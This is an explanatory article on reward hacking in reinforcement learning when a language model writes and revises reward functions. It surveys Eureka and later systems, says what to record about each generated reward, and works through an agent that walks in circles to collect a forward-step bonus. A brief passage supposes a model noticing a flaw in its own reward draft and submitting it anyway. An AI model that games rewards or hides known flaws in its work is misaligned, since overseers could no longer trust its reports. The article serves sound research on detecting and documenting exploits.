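# Reporting reward hacking when a language model writes and revises the reward function

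## How a language model writes and revises a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the software that controls a robot arm, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, computed by a piece of code called the *reward function*. Over thousands or millions of steps, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule that maps observations to actions, to maximize the total reward. A *rollout* is one recorded run of a policy in its environment. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a rollout, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

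Reward functions are hard to write well. In a survey cited in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), 92% of practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% considered their rewards suboptimal. *Eureka* automates this trial and error with a large language model. The model writes reward code, the system trains policies on it, and the model then uses statistics about the training to write a new version. Most later work uses a variant of this *reward-design loop*.

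### One task, two scores

A small example comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic. A robot arm should pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The reward function has three terms,

$$R = R_{\text{reach}} + R_{\text{lift}} + R_{\text{hold}},$$

which pay the arm for approaching the cube, raising it and keeping it raised. A separate number grades the result: if the trained arm manages the two-second hold in eight of ten attempts, it scores 0.8. This second number is the *fitness measure*, $F$. Training pushes $R$ up, and $F$ only comes in afterwards.

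Suppose the lift and hold terms mistakenly use the gripper's height instead of the cube's. The arm learns to brush against the cube and then raise its empty gripper to the marker. It collects nearly all the reward available from $R$, but $F$ is zero. This is an *exploit*, or reward hack, meaning behaviour that earns high generated reward without doing the intended task. "High" means roughly as much as an arm that did the task would earn under the same code, or more. Comparing returns from different reward functions would mean little, since multiplying every term by ten raises the return tenfold without changing the best policy.

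An arm that scores zero on $F$ may be exploiting the generated reward or may have learned nothing. The generated reward is high in the first case and low in the second, so whoever revises the code needs both numbers to tell which it is. If the arm is exploiting the reward, there is a loophole to close. If it has learned nothing, the reward probably gives it too little signal to learn from.

### The reward design problem

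The distinction between reward and fitness predates language models that write code. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) argued that a designer who wants high fitness may do better to reward the agent for something else. To find the best reward, they trained an agent under each of a family of simple rewards, based on features such as the agent's hunger and thirst, and kept the one that left the agent with the highest fitness at the end.

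Ma and colleagues adapt this framework. A reward design problem, in their version, has four parts:

- a world model $M$, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions and the rule by which one state leads to the next;
- a space $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions;
- a learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}_M$, which takes a reward function and returns a policy trained on it in $M$;
- a fitness measure $F$, which takes a policy and returns a single number.

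In *Eureka* all four exist as code. Given a text that describes the task, the aim is to output reward code $R$ for which

$$F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$$

is as large as possible. The expression reads from the inside out: write $R$, train a policy on it, score the policy. Nothing in it scores $R$ directly.

The main reason not to train directly on $F$ is that it gives a policy too little information to learn from. For a task in which a robot must open a cabinet, the fitness measure in *Eureka* is 1 if the cabinet is open past a certain point and 0 otherwise, and a robot that starts with random movements will almost never get a 1. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies trained on this task's success signal alone got an average score of 0.00, compared with 0.12 for the reward written by the benchmark's designers and 0.38 for rewards from a new run of Eureka's method. *When LLM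 Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and reports 2.3% success with the environment's sparse reward alone and 97.6% with a reward that a language model had written and revised. A generated reward gives credit for intermediate steps, but unless it is designed carefully, a policy can collect that credit without ever finishing the task.

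Chang and colleagues describe the arrangement as two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy on one fixed reward. The outer loop compares the trained policies by the task metric and picks among the rewards. The inner learner never observes that metric. Selection on $F$ can therefore throw out a candidate whose policy found an exploit, but it cannot keep the learner from finding one. ($F$ is itself only a stand-in for what the designer wants, and policies can score well on it while moving in ways nobody asked for.)

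The formula also includes the learning algorithm, which is easy to overlook when a paper prints a reward function on its own. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed in experiments that a reward function can be overfit to one learning algorithm and its settings, so the same code may do badly with a different algorithm or different settings.

A good $R$ also doesn't have to look like the reward an expert would write. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tracked the distance between each round's best generated reward and the reward shipped with the benchmark, for four methods on ten robot-manipulation tasks. Over five rounds, the distance shrank significantly in one of the 40 method-task combinations and grew in ten. Closeness to the shipped reward had practically no correlation with the benchmark score (−0.08), so a reader learns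 little about how well the best generated reward trains a policy by comparing it with the shipped one.

### Eureka's algorithm, line by line

In outline, with the settings that Ma and colleagues used, one run of the search goes as follows.

```
inputs: task description, environment code, language model, fitness measure F
repeat 5 times:
    sample 16 reward functions from the language model
    train a policy on each one and score the policy with F
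    put the best of the 16, with its training statistics, into the next prompt
    if it beats the best reward so far, store it
output: the stored reward
```

The prompt includes a task description, often a single sentence, such as that a simulated ant should run forward as fast as possible. It also includes the part of the environment's source code that computes the agent's observations, which a script extracts, leaving out any existing reward code. This code gives the model the names of the available variables, but the model sees no reward template or worked example. The prompt also requires the reward function to return each component of the reward separately, along with the total, which makes the later feedback possible.

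*Sampling.* The language model, a March 2023 version of GPT-4, independently produces 16 candidate reward functions. Some do not run, but in every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, the first round of 16 included at least one working program.

In the published pseudocode, the training and scoring step is $s_k = F(R_k)$. This notation omits the training, which is nearly all of the work. $F$ scores policies, not reward functions, so each of the 16 evaluations requires a complete training run with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each candidate gets only one run, so a decent reward function will look bad if that run is unlucky.

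The next step is feedback, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. At intervals during training, the system samples the value of every reward component, the task score and the episode length, then turns the series into text. The prompt advises the language model to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, to rescale, rewrite or drop a component that hardly changes, and to scale down a component that is much larger than the others. The advice does not cover a component that rises while task success does not, which is how an exploit would typically appear in these statistics. The language model may well notice such a pattern, but no step of the algorithm requires it to report one.

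Ma and colleagues print one example of a revision, for a robot hand that must rotate an object to a target orientation. The first version rewards small rotation error through a term $e^{-20d}$, where $d$ is the error, and the revision sharpens it to $e^{-30d}$. As printed, the original distance term is the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, added with a plus sign, so the hand would get more reward by keeping its fingers away. The revision changes this term to $e^{-10x}$, where $x$ is the distance, which rewards closeness. The annotation on this edit, "changing functional form", is accurate but omits that the edit also reverses what the term rewards. A third change adds a penalty on rotation speed.

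The system stores the best reward function of the whole run, but the next prompt contains the best of the latest 16, even if that one is worse than the stored one. To save space, Ma and colleagues also keep only the last reward function and its statistics in the model's context. Chang and colleagues criticise this because, after a bad round, the model builds on that round's winner and no longer has a better, earlier reward function in its context. This also matters to anyone reconstructing the search, because the model that writes round four has no access to what went wrong in round two, and the reward function that a paper finally prints may come from the middle of the run and reflect nothing from the later rounds.

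*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one real round of this procedure, on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. The model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed the code check, and the system trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. The system kept the best reward and reported to the model how its components had changed during training, and the model then revised it. The worst policy's success rate doesn't show whether it had found an exploit or failed to learn, and the algorithm doesn't use that distinction.

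### Four hundred candidates, one reported reward

Each search generates 16 candidates in each of five rounds, or 80 in total. Ma and colleagues run this search five times per environment, using random restarts to look for a better maximum, and report the best of the five runs except in one ablation. Each reported reward is therefore selected from up to 400 candidates. The search trains fewer policies than that because some candidates crash, but the winner gets further training runs for its final evaluation. Across all 29 environments, the maximum is 11,600 candidates.

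In 2023, Ma and colleagues claimed that the rewards Eureka found through this search outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, and that the average normalised improvement across tasks was 52%. The 83% apparently counts ties as wins, because in the results section Eureka equals or beats the human reward on all nine tasks of one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total. The 52% is the average gain over the human reward on a scale where training on $F$ alone scores 0 and the human reward scores 1, so it corresponds to an average score of about 1.52. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging because a few tasks gave enormous values. They compared Eureka with one human-written reward per task, and it is unknown how many drafts were discarded before each of those rewards was chosen.

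This success may come partly from revision and partly from drawing many samples. Ma and colleagues found evidence that revision helps. Two rounds of 16 candidates did better than 32 candidates drawn at once, and when they cut the component statistics from the feedback and left only the task score, the average normalised score on one benchmark fell by 28.6%. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested the question again in 2026 with its own implementation of Eureka. With 16 candidates in total, the way they were divided into rounds made no visible difference on seven of ten tasks, but on the other three a single round without feedback did worst. With 80 candidates, one round did about as well on average as ten rounds of eight. Most of these tasks are easy for the setup, so there may have been little left for feedback to improve. Still, a winning reward from such a loop could be the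 best of many first drafts rather than a product of revision.

### Variants of the loop

An earlier paper, *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023), gave the language model less freedom. The model chose the targets and weights for a fixed set of reward terms, such as a penalty on the difference between a robot's body height and a desired height. A planner then computed the motion in real time, without policy training, and a person typed corrections.

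Text2Reward, another early system, lets the model write the reward code freely, then revise it after a person watches videos of rollouts and comments in ordinary language. REvolve asks people to compare pairs of videos and turns their preferences into a ranking like those used for chess players. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues replace the person with a vision-language model, which can judge images. They argue that success rates and reward statistics are coarse signals that allow a policy to reach the nominal goal while ignoring the rest of the instruction.

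Other systems make fewer model calls. CARD, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) present in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, makes one call per round for two rounds, while Eureka makes 16 calls per round for five rounds. Before training on a revised reward, CARD checks whether the reward ranks stored successful rollouts above failed ones. If it doesn't, CARD skips the training and sends the failure back to the model. Wang and colleagues use between one and four calls. They apply simple diagnostic rules to a short training session, called a *probe run*. One rule raises a warning when the generated return is high but task success is low. They call this rule a heuristic, "not proof of reward hacking". A single chain of repairs like this is "feedback" in the terms that Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) define for robot control code in *A Survey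 of Robot-Learning Techniques*. They reserve "search" for systems that keep several candidates and choose among them by running them.

Methods at the other end evolve a population of rewards. Chang and colleagues keep a pool of the five best rewards so far and ask the language model to invent a reward that differs from those in the pool, stabilise the current best, or combine two members into one. *EvoNav* (2026) does something similar for robot navigation. It starts from a simplified version of an existing reward and uses mutation, crossover and new random candidates. A reward's *lineage* is the chain of earlier candidates and feedback from which the model wrote it. In these systems the lineage branches, and a flaw can come from either parent.

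The choice among these designs seems to matter less for performance than the number of papers suggests. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six of them on equal terms, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. REvolve, in a version that replaces the human judges with the benchmark score, performed best on three of four groups of tasks, and no other method consistently beat the rest.

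### What the winning code leaves unknown

The revised reward for the robot hand, with its new penalty on rotation speed, shows how far one can get from the code alone. The penalty applies above a speed of 0.5 and, as printed, subtracts

$$0.2 \cdot e^{-5(v-0.5)}$$

at speed $v$. Just above the threshold it costs the hand 0.2 per step. At $v = 1.5$ it costs about 0.001. A term with the word "penalty" in its name therefore charges for turning slightly too fast and charges almost nothing for turning much too fast. A careful reader can work this out. What the reader cannot work out is why the term exists. Perhaps an earlier policy collected reward by whirling the object around and the model was trying to stop it, or perhaps the model added a speed penalty out of habit, as reward code often has one. It is also unclear whether any trained policy ever reached the speeds at which the penalty fades.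 The component statistics from that training run would go some way towards settling this. The final score would not.

Readers also cannot tell from a winning reward and its score how many candidates came before it in the search, how many of those led to exploits, or whether the last edits fixed anything. Eureka's loop usually gives an exploited candidate a low $F$ and discards it along with the candidates that failed to learn. Wang and colleagues criticize Eureka and Text2Reward for giving "limited insight into why LLM-generated rewards fail", which they attribute to treating reward design mainly as a search for performance.

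Most of the missing history of hand-designed rewards cannot be recovered, because a researcher changes a coefficient, retrains, looks at a video and changes it back without keeping notes. An automated loop has to turn each step into text or numbers, so its software could easily save the prompt, the model's reply, the code, the component values and the scores. Wang and colleagues released their prompts, the generated rewards, the text that the models returned and the logs of individual runs, so that others can repeat the training without calling the language models again. Saved outputs like these will matter more as time passes, because a model that has been withdrawn cannot generate new candidates. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that providers had withdrawn some of the models that earlier methods relied on, which made a fully faithful reproduction difficult if not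 impossible.

Some of the history does happen outside the software. In the same study, people watching the rollout videos noticed that some camera angles hid the outcome a model was supposed to judge, and they had the clips rendered again. They also found inaccurate task descriptions. A log of prompts and scores would not include a repair like the re-rendering unless someone wrote it down.

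## What to record about each generated reward

The same language model can return very different reward functions for the same task, and a small change to the prompt or the environment can change them again. To check where a reward came from, a reader needs a record of everything that went into it. For the second reward in one of Wang and colleagues' runs, in the grid world with the key and the locked door, the record could look like this:

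```
task and run:       DoorKey-8x8, seed 42, round 1
model:              claude-haiku-4-5-20251001
settings:           temperature 0.4
prompt:             full text as sent, with every blank filled in
interface:          environment version, variables the reward can read
parent:             the round 0 reward function
feedback:           probe run results (29% success) and any warnings
raw reply:          full text that the model returned
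extracted code:     the program that training ran, with a checksum
validator outcome:  accepted, or rejected with the reason
human edits:        none, or what changed, who changed it and why
```

A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and using it again repeats the same random choices. The *parent* of a generated reward function is the one the model revised to produce it. A *checksum* is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file.

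### The model and its settings

A name like "GPT-4" covers several versions of a model, and the provider can change which version it serves. Ma and colleagues report the exact version they used, gpt-4-0314. Without the version, a reader who sends the same prompt and gets worse rewards can't tell whether the published result was lucky or the model has changed. When Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, performance fell, although the rewards still matched or beat the human-written ones on most tasks in one of their two benchmarks.

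Settings are harder to standardise, because each provider offers different ones. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and Wang and colleagues set it to 0.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5. They instead report a "high-effort" setting for Claude Opus 5 and that thinking was enabled for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A log with a single field for temperature would omit both, so saving the whole configuration sent to the provider, as they did, is safer.

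### The prompt as sent

Papers often publish prompt templates, which are texts with blanks for software to fill in. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses a model to plan subgoals for an agent in a smaller version of the key-and-door task. Its published template has blanks for the environment's name, the task and a caption of the agent's current state. The caption can change between calls, and if it is wrong, the model may produce a sensible plan for a situation that the agent isn't in. Someone with only the template would blame the model. The study also releases its complete raw outputs and logs, the kind of material needed to catch this error.

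The full prompt also shows how much help the model got. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang et al., 2025) used Eureka's method to train a four-fingered robot hand to rotate objects by touch. The researchers tried other task descriptions before choosing one, because simpler ones were unclear and very detailed ones introduced human biases. The chosen description specifies that the hand should regrasp the object or walk its fingers around it, breaking and remaking contact as it goes. A reader who thought the prompt specified only rotation would think the model had discovered the idea of rewarding these finger movements.

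In the main experiments by Wang and colleagues, every request for a revision includes a fixed warning against per-step bonuses, whatever the probe run showed. So if a revised reward drops such a bonus, the model may have been following the warning. They also tested a longer prompt that documents every variable and lists some design checks. Haiku's first rewards for the key-and-door task led to 58.3% success with the short prompt and 79.2% with the long one. On KeyCorridor, a related task, success was 31.2% with the short prompt and 52.1% with the long one. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the model wrote separate rewards for each prompt and results varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 37 points or more.

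Sometimes one model writes part of another model's prompt. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), a first agent reads a description of the system and works out which quantity (such as a speed or an angle) each position in the data holds. A second agent receives this map and writes the rewards. If the first agent confuses two positions, the second can write reasonable code that rewards the wrong quantity. The human-written description would look fine, so a reader could find the mistake only by checking the saved map.

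### The interface

The *interface* consists of the variables that a reward function can read and what they mean. For Wang and colleagues, these include the agent's position, the object it is carrying and a field called `event_text`, which describes in words what has just happened. One of the rewards they print adds 0.25 the first time this field contains "opened door". If a later version of the environment used "door opened" instead, the reward would still run without errors but never add the bonus. A reader can't tell from the reward code alone whether the phrase matches the environment's wording.

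Wang and colleagues removed this field from both the prompt and the running environment. Success fell slightly on the key-and-door task, from 96.6% to 94.4%, but rose on KeyCorridor from 55.2% to 86.8%. After reading the generated code, they suggest that event descriptions can lead the model to write overly specific rules, while rewards written without them rely more on the agent's position and what it carries.

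The field clearly affects what the model writes, but it is much less clear that removing it improves success. Each condition had only five seeds. The model wrote new rewards for both, so the comparison is unpaired, and the two sets of rewards differ by chance as well as in the missing field. Chance could account for much of the difference in success. The main KeyCorridor experiment, which kept the field, reached 86.7% over ten seeds, so two runs of the same method with the field differed by about as much as the runs with and without it.

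Field and colleagues found a starker difference. Their environment has more than 70 variables, and they changed Eureka's prompt in two ways. The first was to list every variable with its name and type in the opening line of the function the model had to write. The second concerned a bonus for success. By their account, Eureka adds a fixed bonus $B$ to whatever reward the model writes,

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{LLM}} + B,$$

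which can be far too large or too small, since the scale of $R_{\text{LLM}}$ varies widely. They gave the model $B$ and a penalty for early failure as variables that it could scale itself, without telling it what counted as success or failure. With both changes, GPT-4o's solve rate (the share of episodes that scored above 1 on a count of successful partial rotations) was 84%. With Eureka's original prompt, or with either change alone, it was 0%. For Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, on the other hand, the second change alone did as well as both together, at 10% and 16%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may need less help.

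The formula also shows that the model's code may not be the whole reward. Someone who copies $R_{\text{LLM}}$ from a paper and trains without $B$ is using a different reward. The record should therefore include anything the surrounding software adds to the model's reward, and any rescaling or cap.

### Parents, feedback and human edits

A reader needs the parent reward to see what the model changed and the feedback to see what information the model had when it made the change.

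The parent can also be a human-written reward. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the first round's output with one and let Eureka improve it. The algorithm needed no changes, and on all the tasks they selected, the resulting rewards beat both the human-written ones and Eureka's usual ones. They label these runs clearly. Without the label, readers would credit the model with every term it kept from the human version.

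People can also contribute through feedback. Ma and colleagues had a person describe in words how a simulated humanoid should correct its running. The resulting policy ran a bit slower, but a large majority of 20 people who compared videos preferred it to the policy from Eureka's best automatic reward. They print the full exchange, which shows that the person asked for a safer and more stable gait. A reader who saw only the final code could easily think the model came up with that goal.

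Small repairs are easier to forget. If a researcher adds a missing bracket so that a candidate reward function will run, the loop's reported share of working code goes up, and the search may build on a reward that the automatic system would have thrown away. Keeping the code from before and after the edit is enough to show the repair.

### The raw reply and the code that ran

A model's reply often mixes code with explanation, so the software has to extract the reward function. The record should include both the full reply and the extracted code, because an extraction error can look like the model's mistake.

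Wang and colleagues present the first reward from one run as the actual generated code, and a comment in the listing marks one line as a problem, a "continuous per-step bonus". One of the researchers most likely added the comment to help readers. If the model wrote it, the model flagged a flaw in its own first draft and submitted the draft anyway, which would be a much more interesting finding. The raw reply, which they archived, would show who wrote the comment.

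Comments written by the model are also worth keeping. Field and colleagues report that o3-mini wrote long comments linking the weight of each reward component to the performance it had seen. A reader can compare such comments with the feedback the model received, and a comment that cites a result not in the feedback is wrong. The comments don't prove why the model chose a weight.

### Rejected candidates

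Before training, most systems run a *validator*, a program that checks whether a candidate works. Wang and colleagues run each function on dummy inputs in a restricted environment that offers only a few basic operations. If the function fails, the software sends the error back to the model for another attempt, up to three times. They compared three models on two tasks, with ten seeds per task. A full run needs one initial function and three revisions, so each model should produce 80 accepted functions.

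| Model | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80 | 29 |

Opus 5 has four fewer because two of its runs did well enough to stop early. DeepSeek's 29 rejections all came during revision:

- in 14 cases, the software could not extract a function from the reply;
- 11 functions imported a module, which the rules forbid;
- three returned their result in the wrong form;
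- one used `np`, the usual abbreviation for the numerical library NumPy, without defining it.

None of these faults shows that the reward was bad. The 11 imports broke an explicit instruction in the prompt, but a system with looser rules might have trained on those functions. The 14 extraction failures are harder to interpret, because the replies may have contained no usable function or good ones in a format the software didn't recognise. The counts alone don't distinguish these cases, which is one reason to save the text of rejected replies.

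A rejected attempt can also shape the reward that replaces it, because the next prompt includes the error. If the log records only the parent and the accepted revision, some of the changes between them may make no sense. For instance, a model might remove a smoothing function only because its first version had used a forbidden library.

Leaving out rejections can also make a model look more reliable than it is. In the experiments by Field and colleagues, Llama 3.1's best reward produced 5.41 rotations per episode, close to the top score of 5.48 from Gemini 1.5 Flash. But only 45% of Llama's code ran, the lowest share of any model, compared with 93% for DeepSeek-R1, the highest.

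If whole runs drop out, the average covers only the runs that remain. Wang and colleagues tried sampling three rewards and keeping the best on two simulated locomotion tasks. Because of validation failures, only five of ten seeds on one task and four of ten on the other produced results. They warn that this makes the results less reliable. Without that warning, readers could take a table of these results to describe the method in general, rather than only the runs in which the code passed.

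In some systems, failed drafts may never reach the list of candidates. The generator in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* checks that each function runs and returns output of the right type, and sends failing code back for repair. If the log starts after this check, every candidate will appear to have worked the first time.

A ledger of calls to the model helps to expose such gaps. Wang and colleagues archived one that lists 466 attempts, of which 462 got a successful response, at an estimated total cost of $9.49. They calculated the cost from the amount of text processed and the models' prices, not from a bill. The three-model comparison accounts for only 265 accepted and rejected functions, so the other 197 responses probably belong to other experiments. The paper doesn't break the total cost down by model, so readers can't work out what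 DeepSeek's rejections cost.

### Frozen reward code

*Frozen* reward code is code that researchers save exactly as it ran and reuse without asking a model to write it again. Freezing the code protects against losing access to a hosted model. It is also useful while the model is available, because asking again may produce a very different reward.

Wang and colleagues measured how much success rates vary between rewards generated by the same model. On the key-and-door task, they trained policies on ten such rewards with a fixed training seed, and the success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points. When they kept one reward and used ten different training seeds, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. The second figure depends on a single reward function, but in a further test that combined five rewards with five seeds, the choice of reward accounted for 96% of the variance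 (95% interval 66% to 100%). On this task at least, someone with the exact prompt and model but without the reward code could easily end up with a reward that fails. In the same test on KeyCorridor, the choice of reward accounted for 50% of the variance, but that estimate is much less certain.

Public model weights only partly help others reproduce a model's outputs. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can keep running it after the hosted version disappears. But Wang and colleagues used the hosted version, and a local copy with different settings may produce different outputs.

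To reproduce a reward, readers need the environment code it depends on as well as the frozen reward code. In the same study, each reward function can write to a small memory that the environment clears at the start of every episode. The reward uses this memory to give the door bonus only once per episode. If someone reruns the published code without clearing the memory, the agent will get the bonus in its first successful episode and never again, so it will learn from a different reward even though the code is the same.

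Repeating the training can also take a lot of computation. Field and colleagues compared candidates using runs of 150 million simulation steps, then trained with each selected reward five times, for 8 billion steps each time. Few readers will repeat that, so a saved policy is more useful to most of them than the means to train a new one. Smaller studies can make checking much easier. The software for *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* comes with 26 automatic tests, 25 of which run without a language model.

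Frozen code cannot show how often the loop would find a reward this good. Testing that requires new generations from the original model, preferably many.

### What Isaac Lab Eureka saves

Some existing software saves part of this record automatically. According to its README, *Isaac Lab Eureka*, isaac-sim's public version of Eureka for the Isaac Lab robot simulator, saves the output of each iteration and the final results and metrics. It also sends the model's raw replies and the feedback to TensorBoard, a viewer for training logs, and keeps checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) for every valid run.

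The checkpoints are especially useful for studying exploits. A reward that leads to an exploit usually runs without errors, so its policy should be among those saved, and someone could load it later to watch what it does. A candidate that crashes leaves no policy, so the only evidence of it is whatever text the program kept.

The README doesn't make clear whether the logs include the full opening prompt, the exact model version or a reason for each rejection. Anyone who plans to publish results should check this before starting a search, because the program uses models hosted by OpenAI or Microsoft's Azure, and it may be impossible to get the same reply again. Changes that people make between runs, such as rewriting the task description, still need a separate note.

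## How generated rewards are exploited, and how to describe an exploit

Saved code and checkpoints let someone look for exploits after a search has ended. To report an exploit, they need to know how it differs from other bad results and which details readers need to check the claim.

### Three kinds of faulty reward

Wang and colleagues looked through rewards that a language model had written in a single attempt for tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds that includes the key-and-door task. They found two recurring kinds of fault and a third that appeared occasionally.

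*Reward flooding* happens when small per-step bonuses add up to more than the reward for finishing the task. The agent then earns more reward by staying in the episode and collecting bonuses than by finishing the task.

*Misunderstanding the environment* can mean misinterpreting a value or using a variable that doesn't exist. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left, 1 turns it right and 2 moves it forward. A model that mistakes these numbers for directions of travel will reward the wrong movements. Other reward functions use fields that aren't in the environment's description.

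*Weak shaping* means the bonuses are too small, compared with the reward for success, to guide the agent. Wang and colleagues found few examples and had trouble distinguishing them from training that failed for some other reason.

These labels describe faults in the code, and one mistake can fit several of them. Suppose a model mistakes action 1 for "move right" and writes a reward function that adds a bonus of 0.02 each time the agent takes it. The agent can collect the bonus by spinning, so a misunderstanding has produced flooding. If the code instead reads a field that doesn't exist, it may silently use an empty default value, and the agent never receives the bonus. On a training curve, that would look like weak shaping. A report that gives only the label may therefore omit the cause.

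The misunderstandings arose under the short prompt and seem to come largely from missing documentation. Wang and colleagues used the longer prompt, which documents the whole interface, when they compared Haiku, Opus 5 and DeepSeek. An automatic check of the first and last reward function in every run found no undocumented fields and no invalid action numbers.

That check probably can't catch every misunderstanding. For example, if the model mistakes action 1 for "move right" and rewards it, the reward function still uses a valid action number. The longer prompt did include a reminder that actions 0 and 1 are rotations, which makes this mistake less likely.

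### The agent that walked in circles

The clearest case of flooding comes from DoorKey-8×8, the key-and-door task on an eight-by-eight grid. One generated reward added 0.02 for every forward step. The trained agent walked in circles and solved the task only about 5% of the time. By success rate alone, that looks slightly better than the 2.3% achieved with the environment's own reward.

Wang and colleagues describe the accumulated reward as high but give no figure. How high it can get depends on the reward for success and on the step limit. The task's reference page, Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, gives the reward for reaching the goal after $t$ steps as

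$$1 - 0.9 \cdot \frac{t}{t_{\max}},$$

where $t_{\max}$ is the step limit, and zero for failure. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) puts the limit for the 8×8 grid at 640 steps and calculates that an agent that finishes in 18 steps earns 0.9747. *StructRL* (2026) uses a limit of 360 steps for the 6×6 grid, which fits the same pattern, since both limits are ten times the number of squares. Wang and colleagues don't state their own limit, so 640 is an assumption about their runs.

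The arithmetic from here on is the present author's, not theirs. It assumes that the generated reward consists of the environment's own reward plus the forward bonus, with no other terms. In the tightest possible circle, the agent alternates a step forward with a turn, so half of its 640 actions earn the bonus:

$$320 \times 0.02 = 6.4.$$

An agent that finishes in 18 steps, half of them forward, receives a reward of $0.9747 + 9 \times 0.02 \approx 1.15$, less than a fifth of what it would get by circling.

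Reaching the goal ends the episode and cuts off the bonuses. Each step of delay lowers the success reward by $0.9/640$, or about 0.0014, while circling brings in 0.01 per step on average. The agent would therefore earn the most by circling until just before time runs out and then stepping onto the goal. An agent that did this would succeed every time, but the actual agent succeeded about 5% of the time. It probably never learned the route to the goal and collected the immediate bonus instead.

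The learning algorithm doesn't maximise a plain sum, however. Wang and colleagues set the discount to 0.99, so a reward loses 1% of its value for each step that the agent has to wait for it. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, and one 600 steps away keeps about 0.2%. The discounted return from the tight circle is

$$0.02\,(1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots + 0.99^{638}) = 0.02 \cdot \frac{1 - 0.99^{640}}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 1.00.$$

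For the agent that finishes in 18 steps, the success reward is worth $0.9747 \times 0.99^{17} \approx 0.82$, and the forward bonuses add about 0.17. The table compares these two with a larger loop and a slower 28-step solution.

| Behaviour | Plain sum | Discounted by 0.99 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Tight circle for 640 steps, half of them forward | 6.40 | 1.00 |
| Larger loop for 640 steps, three quarters of them forward | 9.60 | 1.5 |
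| Goal in 18 steps, half of them forward | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| Goal in 28 steps, half of them forward | 1.24 | 0.98 |

With the discount, the tight circle and the fast solution earn almost the same return, and only the larger loop earns clearly more. So the size of the circles determines whether this agent had found something much better than finishing the task or something about equally good, and one saved rollout would show how large they were.

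Even when circling and completing the task earn the same total reward, an agent that is still learning is more likely to circle. It gets the bonus on its first step forward, but it gets the success reward only after picking up the key, opening the door and reaching the goal, in that order. An agent that moves more or less at random rarely does all three.

The wording of the bonus also matters, because Wang and colleagues describe it in one place as a reward for every forward *action*. If the code rewarded the action whether or not the agent moved, the agent could push against a wall for the whole episode without ever turning and earn 12.8, or about 2.0 with the discount. The agent circled instead, so the code may have checked that its position had changed, or training may not have reached the exploit with the highest reward. Seeing the line of code would help narrow down why the agent circled.

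### Why a loop can pay

A circle earns reward because the forward bonus depends only on the current step, and no other term takes the reward back later. Wang and colleagues contrast bonuses like this with *potential-based shaping*, which gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount. Suppose that the potential is higher closer to the key. Walking towards the key then earns a bonus, and walking away costs about as much. If a loop of $n$ steps brings the agent back to its starting state $s_0$, the terms in between cancel and the discounted total is

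$$(\gamma^n - 1)\,\Phi(s_0).$$

With a discount below 1 and no negative potentials, this is zero or less, so the agent never gains by walking in circles. Rewards of this form also leave the best policy unchanged.

Many of the rewards in the MiniGrid study gave one-time bonuses, such as the 0.25 for opening the door. An agent can't collect these repeatedly, but Wang and colleagues note that the bonuses can still change which route it prefers.

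### A bonus that may not have caused an exploit

A per-step bonus in the code doesn't prove that a policy exploited it. Another DoorKey reward, the first in the seed 42 run, gave 0.01 per step for holding the key, and the policy trained on it reached 29% success. Wang and colleagues write in one place that this bonus causes reward flooding and in another that it *can*.

The same kind of arithmetic leaves room for doubt. An agent that picks up the key early and then stands still could earn up to about 6.3 as a plain sum. That is far more than the 0.25 for the door and the roughly 0.97 for the goal. But with the discount, even an endless stream of these bonuses is worth only

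$$\frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99} = 1.$$

Suppose instead that the agent opens the door four steps after picking up the key and reaches the goal six steps later. The discounted rewards for the door and the goal come to about $0.24 + 0.88 = 1.12$, so finishing is slightly better than waiting. The code also contains a penalty late in the episode, which makes waiting worth a little less.

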